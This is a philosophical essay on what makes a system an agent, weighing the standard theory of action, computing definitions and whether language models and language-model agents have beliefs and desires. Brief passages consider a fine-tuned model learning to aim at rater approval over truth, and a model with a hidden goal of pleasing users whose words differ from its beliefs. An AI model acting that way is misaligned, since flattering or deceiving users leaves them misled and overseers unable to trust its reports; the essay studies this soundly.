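# What makes a system an agent: mental states, causal unity, and the capacities to decide and learn

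## Agents, actions and kinds of agency

An agent is a system with the capacity to act, and agency is that capacity or its exercise. Apart from a few sceptics, philosophers agree that ordinary adult humans are agents, but they disagree about bacteria, insects, companies, robots and computer programs. The concept relies on a contrast between what something does and what merely happens. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, Ferrero gives the motions of the galaxies and a spontaneous nosebleed as examples of things that merely happen, and a dog chasing a ball as an example of something done. An agent need not always be acting. A person whose arm jerks in a spasm is still an agent, even though the jerk is not something they do.

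Agency is hard to define briefly. Defining it as the capacity to act explains almost nothing, as Ferrero points out, and defining it as the capacity to make things happen would include the sun, which causes sunburn. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the problem its best-known form in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which asks what is left over if one subtracts the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. Many philosophers have taken the question as a request to find a missing ingredient, but that reading is contested. *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* (2022) attributes the question to an imagined speaker whom Wittgenstein means to correct, because it rests on a category mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* lists several philosophers who doubt that action breaks down into simpler parts at all. Anyone who asks what a system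 needs in order to be an agent assumes, at least provisionally, that these philosophers are wrong.

### The standard theory of action

In the 1960s, Donald Davidson proposed the most influential account of what makes an event an action. On this account, which philosophers now call the standard theory, an event is an action if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. A belief represents how things are, while a desire represents a way things could be and moves the agent to bring that about.

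Davidson uses cases like this one from the Stanford Encyclopedia to argue that reasons are causes. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus can give him one. Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair of states would make the trip sensible, but only the first explains why he went. Davidson's explanation for this difference is that the first pair caused the trip and the second did not. Opponents who deny that reasons are causes must explain the difference another way. Some of them point out that Larry would have gone even if there had been no soda, but would have stayed at home if there had been no haircuts. They add that these facts hold because of the purpose of the trip, and that no causal relation between mental states and movements underlies them.

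The theory also has to cover what people do without meaning to. Someone flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Davidson treats this as one event under three descriptions. The person alerts the burglar unintentionally, but the event is still an action because it is intentional under another description. The theory therefore explains unintentional action in terms of intentional action.

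Later philosophers amended the account. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that a person who wants clean teeth, and believes that only a dentist can provide them, must also intend to go to the dentist before they will go. In the newer versions, which according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science have largely replaced the early ones, beliefs and desires produce an intention, which starts and guides the movement. The phrase "in the right way" remains a problem, because a desire can cause the desired movement by accident, for instance by making the person nervous. Other philosophers reject the whole approach and treat causation by the agent, or acts of will, as basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes causation by mental events as by far the most widely accepted framework. Under this framework, an agent is a being whose beliefs, desires and intentions would cause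 the right movements in the right way.

### The computing definition

Computer scientists use the word "agent" far more freely. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from the field. The first, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Such a system realises a function f: P* → A, where P* is the set of finite sequences of percepts (whatever its sensors deliver) and A is the set of available actions. The definition places no condition on how the system computes f, so a printed table of inputs and outputs would be enough, provided that something looked up the entries and carried them out.

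Some of the other six definitions are stricter. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser (1997) require a system to pursue its own agenda over time and so affect what it will sense later. Yonadav Shavit and colleagues (2023) call a system "agentic" only if its actions keep contributing to a goal over an extended period without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves do not require humanlike mental states. They note that a robot may cross a room and do complicated work in it without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

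In computing, a policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every situation; π(a | s) is the usual notation for the probability of action a in situation s. Reinforcement learning is training in which a system's policy changes according to the rewards that follow its actions. Textbooks on reinforcement learning call the learner "the agent" from the start, so the label alone is not evidence that the learner acts in Davidson's sense. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It writes by making these predictions one after another.

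Engineers use the computing definition of an agent to decide which function to build, while Davidson wanted to explain what makes a movement someone's action. Problems arise when people assume that a system that clearly meets the computing definition also meets Davidson's.

### Four cases

The simplest test case is a thermostat that switches the heating on when a room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room is warm enough. People find it natural to say that the thermostat "wants" the room warm because it keeps the temperature nearly constant despite draughts and open windows.

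A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* drags her paralysed prey to the mouth of her burrow, leaves it there while she inspects the inside, then comes out and pulls it in. In a story that Dean Wooldridge told in 1963 and Daniel Dennett later made familiar to philosophers, an experimenter moves the prey a few centimetres during the inspection. The wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and she does this every time the experimenter moves the prey. Real wasps may be less rigid, but the case that matters here is the wasp in the story.

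In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) describes a hungry cat that sees a pigeon and begins to stalk it. When a large dog approaches, the cat breaks off, retreats to lie in the sun and watches to see whether the dog will go away. O'Brien stipulates that hunger and fear move the cat directly, without the cat comparing options or judging that it would be a mistake to continue.

The last case is a language-model agent, a language model that software runs in a loop with memory and tools, so its outputs affect its later inputs. Suppose someone asks it to find out why a program crashes. The model writes a command, the software executes the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the next command depends on that result. Notes in a file keep information available for later steps. The user never lists the steps. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues that artificial agency is both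 useful and risky because a person often cannot specify every plan and sub-goal in advance and so leaves the system to identify and start them.

### Having beliefs and being usefully described as having them

Whether the standard theory covers these cases depends on what it takes to have a belief or a desire. Dennett is the best-known defender of instrumentalism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains and predicts its behaviour well. A chess program is easier to predict if one supposes that it wants to capture the queen, so an instrumentalist has no obvious reason to deny that it does. Realists hold that beliefs and desires require particular internal representations that play the right causal role, and that good predictions are at most evidence of these.

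Most defenders of the standard theory are realists of some kind, but they disagree about whether the cat has beliefs. Davidson thought that beliefs require language, so the cat would have none. Others attribute beliefs to animals whenever beliefs best explain what the animals do. Kim Sterelny argues that a drive, a simpler mechanism that doesn't represent a goal, sometimes explains behaviour as well as a desire would. The wasp's routine looks like a candidate for this kind of explanation. The language-model agent raises a different difficulty, because talk of its goals is plainly useful to the people who work with it, but its internal states are much harder to establish.

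Beliefs also come in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is likely might have a credence of 0.8 in rain. Credences let us define what it means to choose well given one's own beliefs and values. The expected value of an action a is the sum of P(o | a) × V(o) over all outcomes o, where P(o | a) is the agent's credence that o will follow a, and V(o) is the value the agent places on o.

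### Minimal, intentional and reflective agency

Some accounts of agency don't require beliefs. The simplest goal-directed activity they count as agency, which involves no reasoning or self-reflection, is called minimal agency. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues gave the standard treatment in 2009, and Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, summarises their three conditions. The system must distinguish itself from its environment without relying on an observer to do so. It must be the active party in its exchange with that environment. And it must regulate the exchange by its own norms, by which it can succeed or fail. A bacterium qualifies because it works to keep itself in existence. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2026), Barandiaran traces the most basic agent back to a protocell, a simple forerunner of the living cell, and the exchanges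 with its surroundings that keep it alive.

Barandiaran and colleagues concluded that artificial systems did not reach even this level. Longin thinks that they do, because programs are distinguishable from their surroundings, use resources to act on them and pursue goals such as minimising an error. The third reason is doubtful, because Longin's own summary requires the system to generate its norms itself. A goal written in by a programmer does not obviously meet that condition, and neither does a temperature that a householder sets on a thermostat.

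The standard theory describes intentional agency, the capacity to act because of states such as beliefs and desires. If the theory covers only this kind of agency, it is compatible with simpler agents that have no beliefs. Still, Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of anything more elementary. O'Brien argues that intentional agency requires not only internal states that guide behaviour but also flexibility in the face of obstacles and the ability to revise information rationally. The cat in the story meets these conditions, but the wasp does not. One of her reasons for adding them is that a category containing both bees and adult humans would support few interesting generalisations.

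Reflective agency involves attitudes towards one's own attitudes. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in having second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have and to act on. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be free of that desire. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) order kinds of agency from least to most demanding. They allow that even a thermostat is an agent in a very broad sense. Above that they place intentional agency, then reflective agency, in which a system can endorse or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions, and then rational agency, in which it can also assess whether those states are justified. They argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or "robustly agentic", and that such systems might have interests that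 matter morally for their own sake.

### Threshold or degrees

A ladder of kinds of agency suggests that agency comes in degrees. On the standard theory, there is a threshold, and a system either has the right organisation or lacks it. Some recent work looks for a single dividing line elsewhere. Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, proposes that the essential property is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, that is, to represent what would happen if one did this or that. He means the definition to cover both natural and artificial agents, though it would exclude a thermostat.

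Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, offers the most developed alternative, in which a system has a profile on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Minimal form | More demanding form |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Attributing goals helps to predict or explain the behaviour | The system works out the expected value of actions from what they lead to and what that is worth |
| Autonomy | It starts behaving without anyone's prompting | Its behaviour owes more to learning than to built-in knowledge |
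| Efficacy | It affects a physical or virtual environment while a human supervises | It affects the physical world without human help or monitoring |
| Planning | It has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others | It pursues plans over long stretches of time |
| Intentionality | It has beliefs and acts for reasons | It can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them |

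The last row simplifies Dung's proposal that a system has intentional agency if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons. He leaves open whether a system could come to own its reasons in a less sophisticated way.

On this account, one system is more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one, so many pairs can't be ranked. The cat starts her own activity and acts on the physical world unaided, while a language-model agent may plan over more steps, so it would be a mistake to ask which has more agency overall. A system's profile can also change as technology develops. Dung denied efficacy to language models that only produce text for a human to act on. The same model gains some efficacy if it has tools to edit files or send messages, though it may still score low on autonomy because it waits for someone to set it a task.

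Dung's scheme still requires an agent to have minimal goal-directedness. He imagines a robot that picks its movements entirely at random. It needs no prompting and it changes its surroundings, but Dung concludes that it is not an agent because it isn't trying to bring anything about. The requirement is a low one. Following Dennett, he asks only that it be useful to attribute goals to the system, which needs no deeper cognitive state. A chess program meets this requirement, but a pocket calculator does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because it maintains a state against disturbance, but talking about its goal adds little to a description of its switch.

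There can be a line between agents and everything else even if agents differ greatly from one another. These differences matter to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for a practical reason, because a system that follows a fixed workflow calls for less oversight than one that acts independently. They grade systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and leave out beliefs. Differences of degree cannot settle where the line between agents and non-agents falls. Ferrero raises the further possibility that higher capacities transform the lower ones rather than simply adding to them. A reasoning agent's way of wanting food would then differ in kind from a cat's.

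Dung and Davoody Beni distinguish agents from non-agents without requiring full-blown beliefs and desires. The standard theory makes these states central to agency and adds only that they must cause behaviour in the right way. Philosophers have proposed several further requirements, including credences that cohere over time, causal unity among the system's parts, and the capacities to decide and to learn. If a system has beliefs and desires, by whatever test one prefers, what else, if anything, does it need to be an agent?

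## Beliefs and desires in artificial systems

The standard theory requires beliefs and desires, and philosophers developed their accounts of these states with humans and animals in mind. Instrumentalists and realists often disagree about whether software has them.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's instrumentalism starts from a method of prediction that he called the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given what it could have observed, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. They then predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which predicts from materials and the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as its makers intended. Most people take the design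 stance towards an alarm clock. They can't do this with a strong chess program, because they don't know how it works and couldn't trace its calculations in time, but they can use the intentional stance to predict that it will try to save its queen.

Dennett turned the method into a theory of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes his conclusion that any system whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He argued in 1991 that the patterns people find when they take the intentional stance are really there in the behaviour, so he did not mean that beliefs are fictions.

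Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that instrumentalists like Dennett avoid attributing beliefs to thermostats by requiring that such attributions explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermostat doesn't meet this requirement, since a description of its switch predicts everything it does. The case for attributing beliefs to the wasp in Wooldridge's story is even weaker. A rational creature that had just found her burrow empty would have no reason to search it again just because her prey had moved a few centimetres, so the intentional stance gives the wrong prediction every time, while a simple rule about prey at the entrance gives the right one. The language-model agent looking for the cause of a crash clearly meets the requirement, because the best way to predict its next command is to ask what it believes the cause to be.

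DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that the view still ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. A related difficulty is that the comparison with other explanations seems to depend on who is explaining. If engineers learned to predict the agent's commands from its circuits, they would no longer need to mention beliefs, but it would be odd if the agent lost its beliefs as a result. Dennett argued that observers who could predict human behaviour entirely from physics would still overlook a real pattern in it, and he could say the same about software.

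### Quasi-beliefs

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, keeps Dennett's test but does not claim that a system that passes it has beliefs. He calls his position quasi-interpretivism, after "interpretivism", another name for the instrumentalist view. He defines quasi-believing that p as being "behaviorally interpretable as believing that p" under an appropriate interpretation scheme, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. Interpretivists offer this same condition as a theory of what belief is, while Chalmers uses it only to stipulate the meaning of a new word.

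Quasi-beliefs can still explain behaviour. If the agent quasi-believes a missing file causes the crash, and quasi-desires to stop the crash, it will look for the file, other things being equal. Two people can accept this explanation even if one thinks the agent has real beliefs and the other thinks that is absurd.

The definition leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are ever beliefs, and what more a system would need if they are not. It also depends on what counts as an "appropriate" interpretation scheme. Suppose the agent tries to repair the program and fails. It could be interpreted as wanting to repair the program but being mistaken about how, or as wanting the program to stay broken and knowing what it was doing. Both interpretations fit this one attempt, so an appropriate scheme must do more than fit the behaviour. It might have to select simpler interpretations, or cover what the agent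 would do in other situations. Chalmers accepts that language models are inconsistent on some subjects and says that they lack quasi-beliefs there. He thinks their behaviour elsewhere is consistent enough to support a great many quasi-beliefs.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the test is too easy to pass. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements back into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon has the impression that ELIZA and a modern language model differ in kind, and he thinks philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Chalmers's definition allows them to do so. The objection would be more damaging to an instrumentalist, who has no separate category of real belief to account for the difference.

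### Sentences that work as beliefs

Realists want to know what is going on inside. Jerry Fodor, one of the most influential realists, held in 1987 that a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet three conditions:

1. They are semantically evaluable. A belief can be true or false, and a desire can be satisfied or unsatisfied.
2. They have causal powers.
3. The generalisations of commonsense psychology are largely true of them. One such generalisation is that people who want something, and believe that a certain act will get it for them, tend to perform the act.

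A shopping list shows why Fodor needs the last condition. The words on it have meanings and cause purchases, but the shopper, rather than the list, combines "buy milk" with other items to produce new conclusions or plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some language-model agents meet all three conditions. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident was a program with a written backstory that gave its occupation, relationships and goals. The program recorded the resident's observations as English sentences in a "memory stream". A language model scored these memories for importance, picked out the relevant ones and drew general conclusions from them. It then used them to write a plan for the day, which it could revise as things happened. One resident's backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party.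 That resident visited everyone in town to invite them and ask what they would like to do at the party, then used their answers in its planning.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the belief that P with a sentence in the memory stream that states P, and the desire for P with a sentence of the form "You desire that P". English sentences are true or false, the stored sentences affect what the resident does, and one can use them to reason about its behaviour in the ordinary way. Fodor proposed that people think in an inner language, the "language of thought". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that in these agents that language is English.

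The argument also applies to the agent investigating the crash. If its notes file contains the sentence "the crash happens only when the input is empty", it should stop testing other inputs, and if someone deletes the sentence, it may well start testing them again. This is better evidence of a belief than a good prediction alone, because it identifies a particular state and shows how it affects the agent's behavior.

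However, the sentence has no effect until the language model reads it. The model works out what follows from the sentence, connects it with the goal and chooses a command, so Fodor's third condition is met only if the model does these things reliably. A realist may reasonably say that the file is more like the shopping list and that any real beliefs are in the model that reads it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also acknowledge that some theories are more demanding than Fodor's. Psychofunctionalists define belief by the role that a scientific theory of human cognition gives it, and software may have no state with that role. Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer.

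### Representations inside the model

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines whether the language model itself has robust internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. An earlier preprint stated that a model with both would have beliefs and desires. The introduction to the version published in 2026 omits that sentence and claims only that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of such representations and dispositions.

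A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them through many layers of calculation. To find out what information the activations carry, researchers train a separate program, called a probe, to predict some fact from them alone. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with Othello-GPT, a small language model they had trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

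This does not establish that the model uses the information. The activations might only preserve the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to compute the board from them. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations to match a different board. The model's predictions changed to suit the new board, even when the predicted moves were illegal in the actual game. So the model's predictions depended on information about the board carried in its activations.

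Later work both strengthened and complicated this picture. In 2024 other researchers argued that Othello-GPT derives its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced chains of intermediate steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the model wrote poetry, it activated features for possible rhymes before writing the line that led up to them. It answered some factual questions by combining separately stored facts, and used many of the same features for a concept in English, French and Chinese.

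Goldstein and Levinstein check several other conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. Some require a system's states to mirror the structure of what they represent, as a map does. GPT-3, a model trained only on text, could learn to match colour words with numerical colour codes from a few examples of reds, and then do the same for blues. Other conditions require a history of selection, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training supplies one because it keeps the internal settings that reduce errors. They also report that some models that had learned "A is B" could not answer questions about "B is A", and that some that gave good directions had inconsistent internal maps. They still conclude that language models have robust internal representations. The editing experiments support this most strongly, because good answers alone could have come from some other mechanism.

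A system can represent a proposition without believing it. Philosophers call belief and desire propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a proposition, and someone can believe, hope or merely suppose the same proposition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore argues that to understand a model, researchers need to find its attitudes to whole propositions as well as the concepts inside it. For example, a probe might show that a model represents "this square is black" without showing that the model believes it. Some researchers claimed in 2023 to have found an internal distinction between what models treat as true and what they treat as false, but Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann later argued that these studies were flawed.

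### Whether the states aim at truth

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024, revised November 2025), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that some language models have no beliefs even if they represent the world. They first address the argument that language models have beliefs because they know, for example, that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something involves believing it. Learning a fact from a language model doesn't show that the model knows it, because people can also learn from objects that know nothing, such as a dictionary or animal tracks in the snow.

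Their own argument concerns models that have only gone through pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict how a large body of text continues. It runs as follows:

1. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief. A false belief is defective simply because it is false.
2. The standard of correctness for a model's internal states comes from what training optimises the model to do.
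3. Pre-training optimises a language model only to match the probabilities with which words follow one another in its training text.
4. The internal states of a purely pre-trained model are therefore correct or defective only according to how much they help with this task.
5. None of these states has truth as its standard of correctness, so none of them is a belief.

Hofweber and colleagues illustrate the opening premise with someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant. Imagining something false is not in itself a mistake, but believing it is, even if the belief gives the person confidence in the kitchen.

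The argument is compatible with a model building a detailed picture of the world in order to predict text. But Hofweber and colleagues point out that a simple but inaccurate picture might sometimes predict the text best, and would then serve its purpose despite being inaccurate.

A representation can also be true but useless for prediction. Suppose that nearly everyone who writes about a certain battle gives the wrong year, and that a model has an internal state that represents the right one. If that state were a belief, it would be a perfectly good one. But pre-training rewards accurate predictions, and the state never improves the model's predictions and sometimes makes them worse. Truth and usefulness for prediction are therefore different standards, and the argument is right to separate them.

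The case gives less support to the premise that training fixes the standard. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, and most truths contribute to neither. An animal gains nothing by representing the exact number of stones on a hillside, and one that takes every rustle for a predator may live longer because of its mistakes. If the shaping process always set the standard, human beliefs would aim at survival. One could reply that human beliefs helped people survive by being true, so truth is their function, as pumping blood is the heart's. But someone who thinks pre-trained models have beliefs can say the same about them. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that representing the world is an efficient means of predicting text, in which case training may select for states that track the world. Hofweber and colleagues answer that truth would still matter only as a means to prediction.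 They would have to explain why this disqualifies the model's states but not ours. Their argument is a good reason not to infer belief from accurate representation alone, but it doesn't prove that pre-trained models have no beliefs.

The conclusion does not cover most of the models people use. After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and the developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truthful answers, training can select internal states for their contribution to truthfulness, and truth can become part of the standard of correctness for those states. They think a camera could have a similar effect by making the model's states respond to what the camera records. They think training on text that someone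 had chosen for its truth could also have this effect, though not training on text that merely happened to be true.

Hofweber and colleagues raise a doubt about their own proposal. Raters reward answers they believe to be true, but they also reward answers for being helpful or concise, so a model might learn to aim at approval rather than truth. A reward that depended on whether a program ran would avoid this problem, at least for beliefs about programs. They conclude only that fine-tuned models "might well have beliefs", and propose measuring how strongly a model believes something from its probabilities of answering yes and no.

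### Dispositions to act

A system might have many true representations and still not want anything. In 1984, Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other, so on his account nothing can have one without the other. A person desires an outcome if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce it in a world where their beliefs were true. They believe a proposition if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires in a world where that proposition and their other beliefs were true.

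Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing only text does not rule out a language model's being able to act, since a person who could only write would still have beliefs and desires. They first look for goal-directed behaviour in games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A 2024 study found that an early version of ChatGPT offered more as the proposer if it had previously played the other role. This shows some sensitivity to experience, but it hardly shows that the model wanted anything.

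Coding agents, a more recent kind of language-model agent, are better evidence. They split large tasks into parts, write and test code across many files, and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe such a system as having beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's requirements, and an intention to follow its plan. But they give three reasons for caution, which are not equally strong.

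One reason to doubt that AI agents have beliefs and desires is that the user supplies the goal, but an employee who adopts a manager's goal can pursue it as intentionally as any other. Another is that many agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones. That counts against lasting beliefs, but a person with severe amnesia still believes things, and agents that keep notes avoid part of the problem. A more serious reason is that pre-training, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's request all shape what the agent does, without a clear ranking of goals to unify them. An apparent desire may be several separate tendencies that happen to favor the same actions in one task.

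Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have robust dispositions to act. They think realists are better placed than instrumentalists to answer this question, because researchers can inspect every activation in a model and may discover which ones guide its behaviour.

### The case from imitation

The sceptics' best argument is that imitation could explain the same behaviour. Language models train on text written by people with beliefs and desires. A system that continues this text well will write what believers write, whether or not it believes anything, just as an actor can speak a doctor's lines without knowing any medicine. Sceptics can also cite the observation by Murray Shanahan and others that a small change in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour. This is what one would expect if the system imitates whatever the wording suggests, and it is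 hard to reconcile with pursuing one goal by whatever means are available. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires.

Experiments contradict versions of the sceptical argument in which imitation means repeating memorised text, because models can succeed on cases missing from their training. Li and colleagues left out every Othello game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and their model did equally well on games that began with it. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained another small model to do a kind of clock arithmetic. It at first memorised its examples and failed on new ones, but much later in training it developed a general method that worked for both.

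A sceptic could accept these results and agree that the model represents the world, but argue that it uses these representations to play a character. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess while another writes poems and has no interest in chess. Alternatively, the model may have one stable goal across conversations, such as pleasing the user, and what it writes may often differ from what it believes.

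Without independent evidence, the suggestion of a hidden goal explains too much, because any inconsistency could count as a lie. The suggestion that there are separate agents is more promising. The crash-hunting agent may behave differently tomorrow in another conversation, but if it responds sensibly to new evidence throughout the present task, its beliefs and desires can help explain what it does during that task. This reply works only to the extent that the agent's behaviour is stable, so Goldstein and Levinstein call for tests of whether a model's strategies survive changes in its instructions. If an agent abandoned the repair because the user had rephrased the request, the sceptic would have a strong case.

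Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give a different reason for scepticism in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that outputs have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. But a claim about meaning does not settle whether a system has a mind. As Goldstein and Levinstein note, a person who recites French sentences by sound alone has beliefs and desires whether or not they are saying something meaningful. And since the argument assumes that models lack the relevant intentions, it cannot be evidence that they lack them.

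### From beliefs to agency

How much a belief attribution shows about agency depends on the theory of belief behind it. Instrumentalists attribute beliefs and desires to a system because it behaves as if it acts on them, so they cannot easily accept the attribution and deny that the system acts intentionally. They still have to say which desire a given action served. The coding agent may have run a test to find the fault or because users like to see tests, and either desire would make sense of what it did. As with Larry's haircut and his cream soda, an interpreter would need to know what the agent would have done if the test could have satisfied only one of the two desires.

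Realists require more than internal representation to count a system as an agent. Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, but it only predicts legal moves, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it wants to win. It may have something like beliefs without any desires. The coding agent is a stronger candidate for having both, though a realist would still want to know whether its internal states guide its commands in a stable way.

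Chalmers calls the language models that people talk to "quasi-agents", which leaves open whether they are agents, just as it is open whether they have beliefs. He associates each quasi-agent with the thread of a particular conversation rather than with the model as a whole, so it is also unclear what exactly would be acting. A system that clearly had beliefs and desires would still satisfy the standard theory only if those states could cause its behaviour in the right way.

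## Why having mental states may not be enough

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, a race of conscious, intelligent creatures who cannot act. They live rooted to the surface of their planet and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have beliefs about it and want it to be one way rather than another, though they know they cannot change it. Their bodies can't produce behaviour of any kind, and Strawson added that they are "not even disposed to behave in any way", so nobody watching them could tell what they think or feel. They can't direct their own thoughts either. Images and ideas come to them, but they can't set out to imagine something.

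If the Weather Watchers are possible, having beliefs and desires is not enough to make something an agent. They presumably keep themselves alive somehow, so someone who counts bacteria as minimal agents might also count the Weather Watchers, but not because of their beliefs and desires.

### Desires that cannot lead to action

Many philosophers would reply that the Weather Watchers don't have desires. Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, and the most obvious effect of a desire is action. Theories like Stalnaker's, which treat desires as dispositions to act, are the most widely held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). If these theories are right, Strawson's description contradicts itself, because creatures with no disposition to act could not want snow.

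Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017), agree that desires involve dispositions to act, but think the Weather Watchers can have them. Their example is Wendy, a Weather Watcher who longs for snow and hates rain. If she could imagine things at will, she would imagine snow if she believed that this would bring snow, but she would not imagine rain if she believed that this would bring rain. Since her present state of mind accounts for the difference, Döring and Eker conclude that she has a disposition to act that she can never act on.

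In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) defends Strawson's rule that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning the thing into an agent. Without this rule, a pile of the chemicals in Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would applaud if someone arranged it into a person like him. Milligan treats paralysis differently because a paralysed person is still an agent, and part of their frustration comes from having dispositions that don't lead to action. Wendy has never been able to do anything, so giving her the power to imagine things at will looks very much like turning her into an agent, which the rule forbids.

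Even if Döring and Eker are right about Wendy's disposition, it doesn't help her to act. They also deny, for a separate reason, that she has desires. In their view, people who think that nothing they could do would help to bring about an outcome can only wish for it, not desire it. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on what people believe rather than on what they can do. If Wendy came to believe, falsely, that concentrating on snow would help, Döring and Eker would no longer have this reason to call her attitude a wish, but she would be just as helpless.

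A functionalist could insist that a real desire requires a disposition its owner can exercise. This would rule out the Weather Watchers, but it would also make the ability to act part of the definition of desire. We would have to know whether a machine could act before we could know whether it had desires, so its desires could not explain what made it an agent. The stricter definition also excludes some serious cases of wanting, such as Milligan's example of bereaved people who want someone back and know that nothing can be done.

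Other theories of desire are compatible with the Weather Watchers. Strawson connected desire with dispositions to feel pleasure and displeasure. Timothy Schroeder connects it with a kind of learning from rewards, so even a creature that cannot move or feel could have desires. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story refutes the view that wanting is a disposition to act, but doubts that Strawson argues much for his own account. The case against the functionalist does not depend on that account. Whether we call Wendy's attitude a desire or a wish, she needs something more before she can act.

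### Movements with the wrong kind of cause

The Weather Watchers' desires never produce movements. In 1973 Davidson described a man whose desire does produce the movement he wants, although he does not act. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His belief and desire have caused the movement that they gave him a reason to make, but he lost his grip rather than letting go.

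Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In another well-known case, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him accidentally kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew does not kill his uncle intentionally, but he is at least driving, whereas the climber does not act at all. Beliefs can have similar effects without any matching desire. In Dennis Stampe's example, a tennis player thinks that a certain way of serving will produce a double fault and becomes so nervous that he serves that way.

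The climber is an agent because he can do plenty of other things. But a creature whose desires only ever moved it by such accidents would never act, even though its beliefs and desires would regularly cause the movements that suited them. Defenders of the standard theory therefore need to explain what it means for mental states to cause a movement "in the right way". They can't just say that the agent must control the movement, because control is part of what they are trying to explain.

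One proposal is that the movement must be sensitive to the agent's reasons. When someone deliberately lowers a friend on a rope, how they do it depends on what they want and believe. They let the rope out slowly if they want a gentle descent, and they stop if they see a ledge in the way. But the nervous climber's hand would have loosened in just the same way if he had wanted to wait until his partner reached a ledge.

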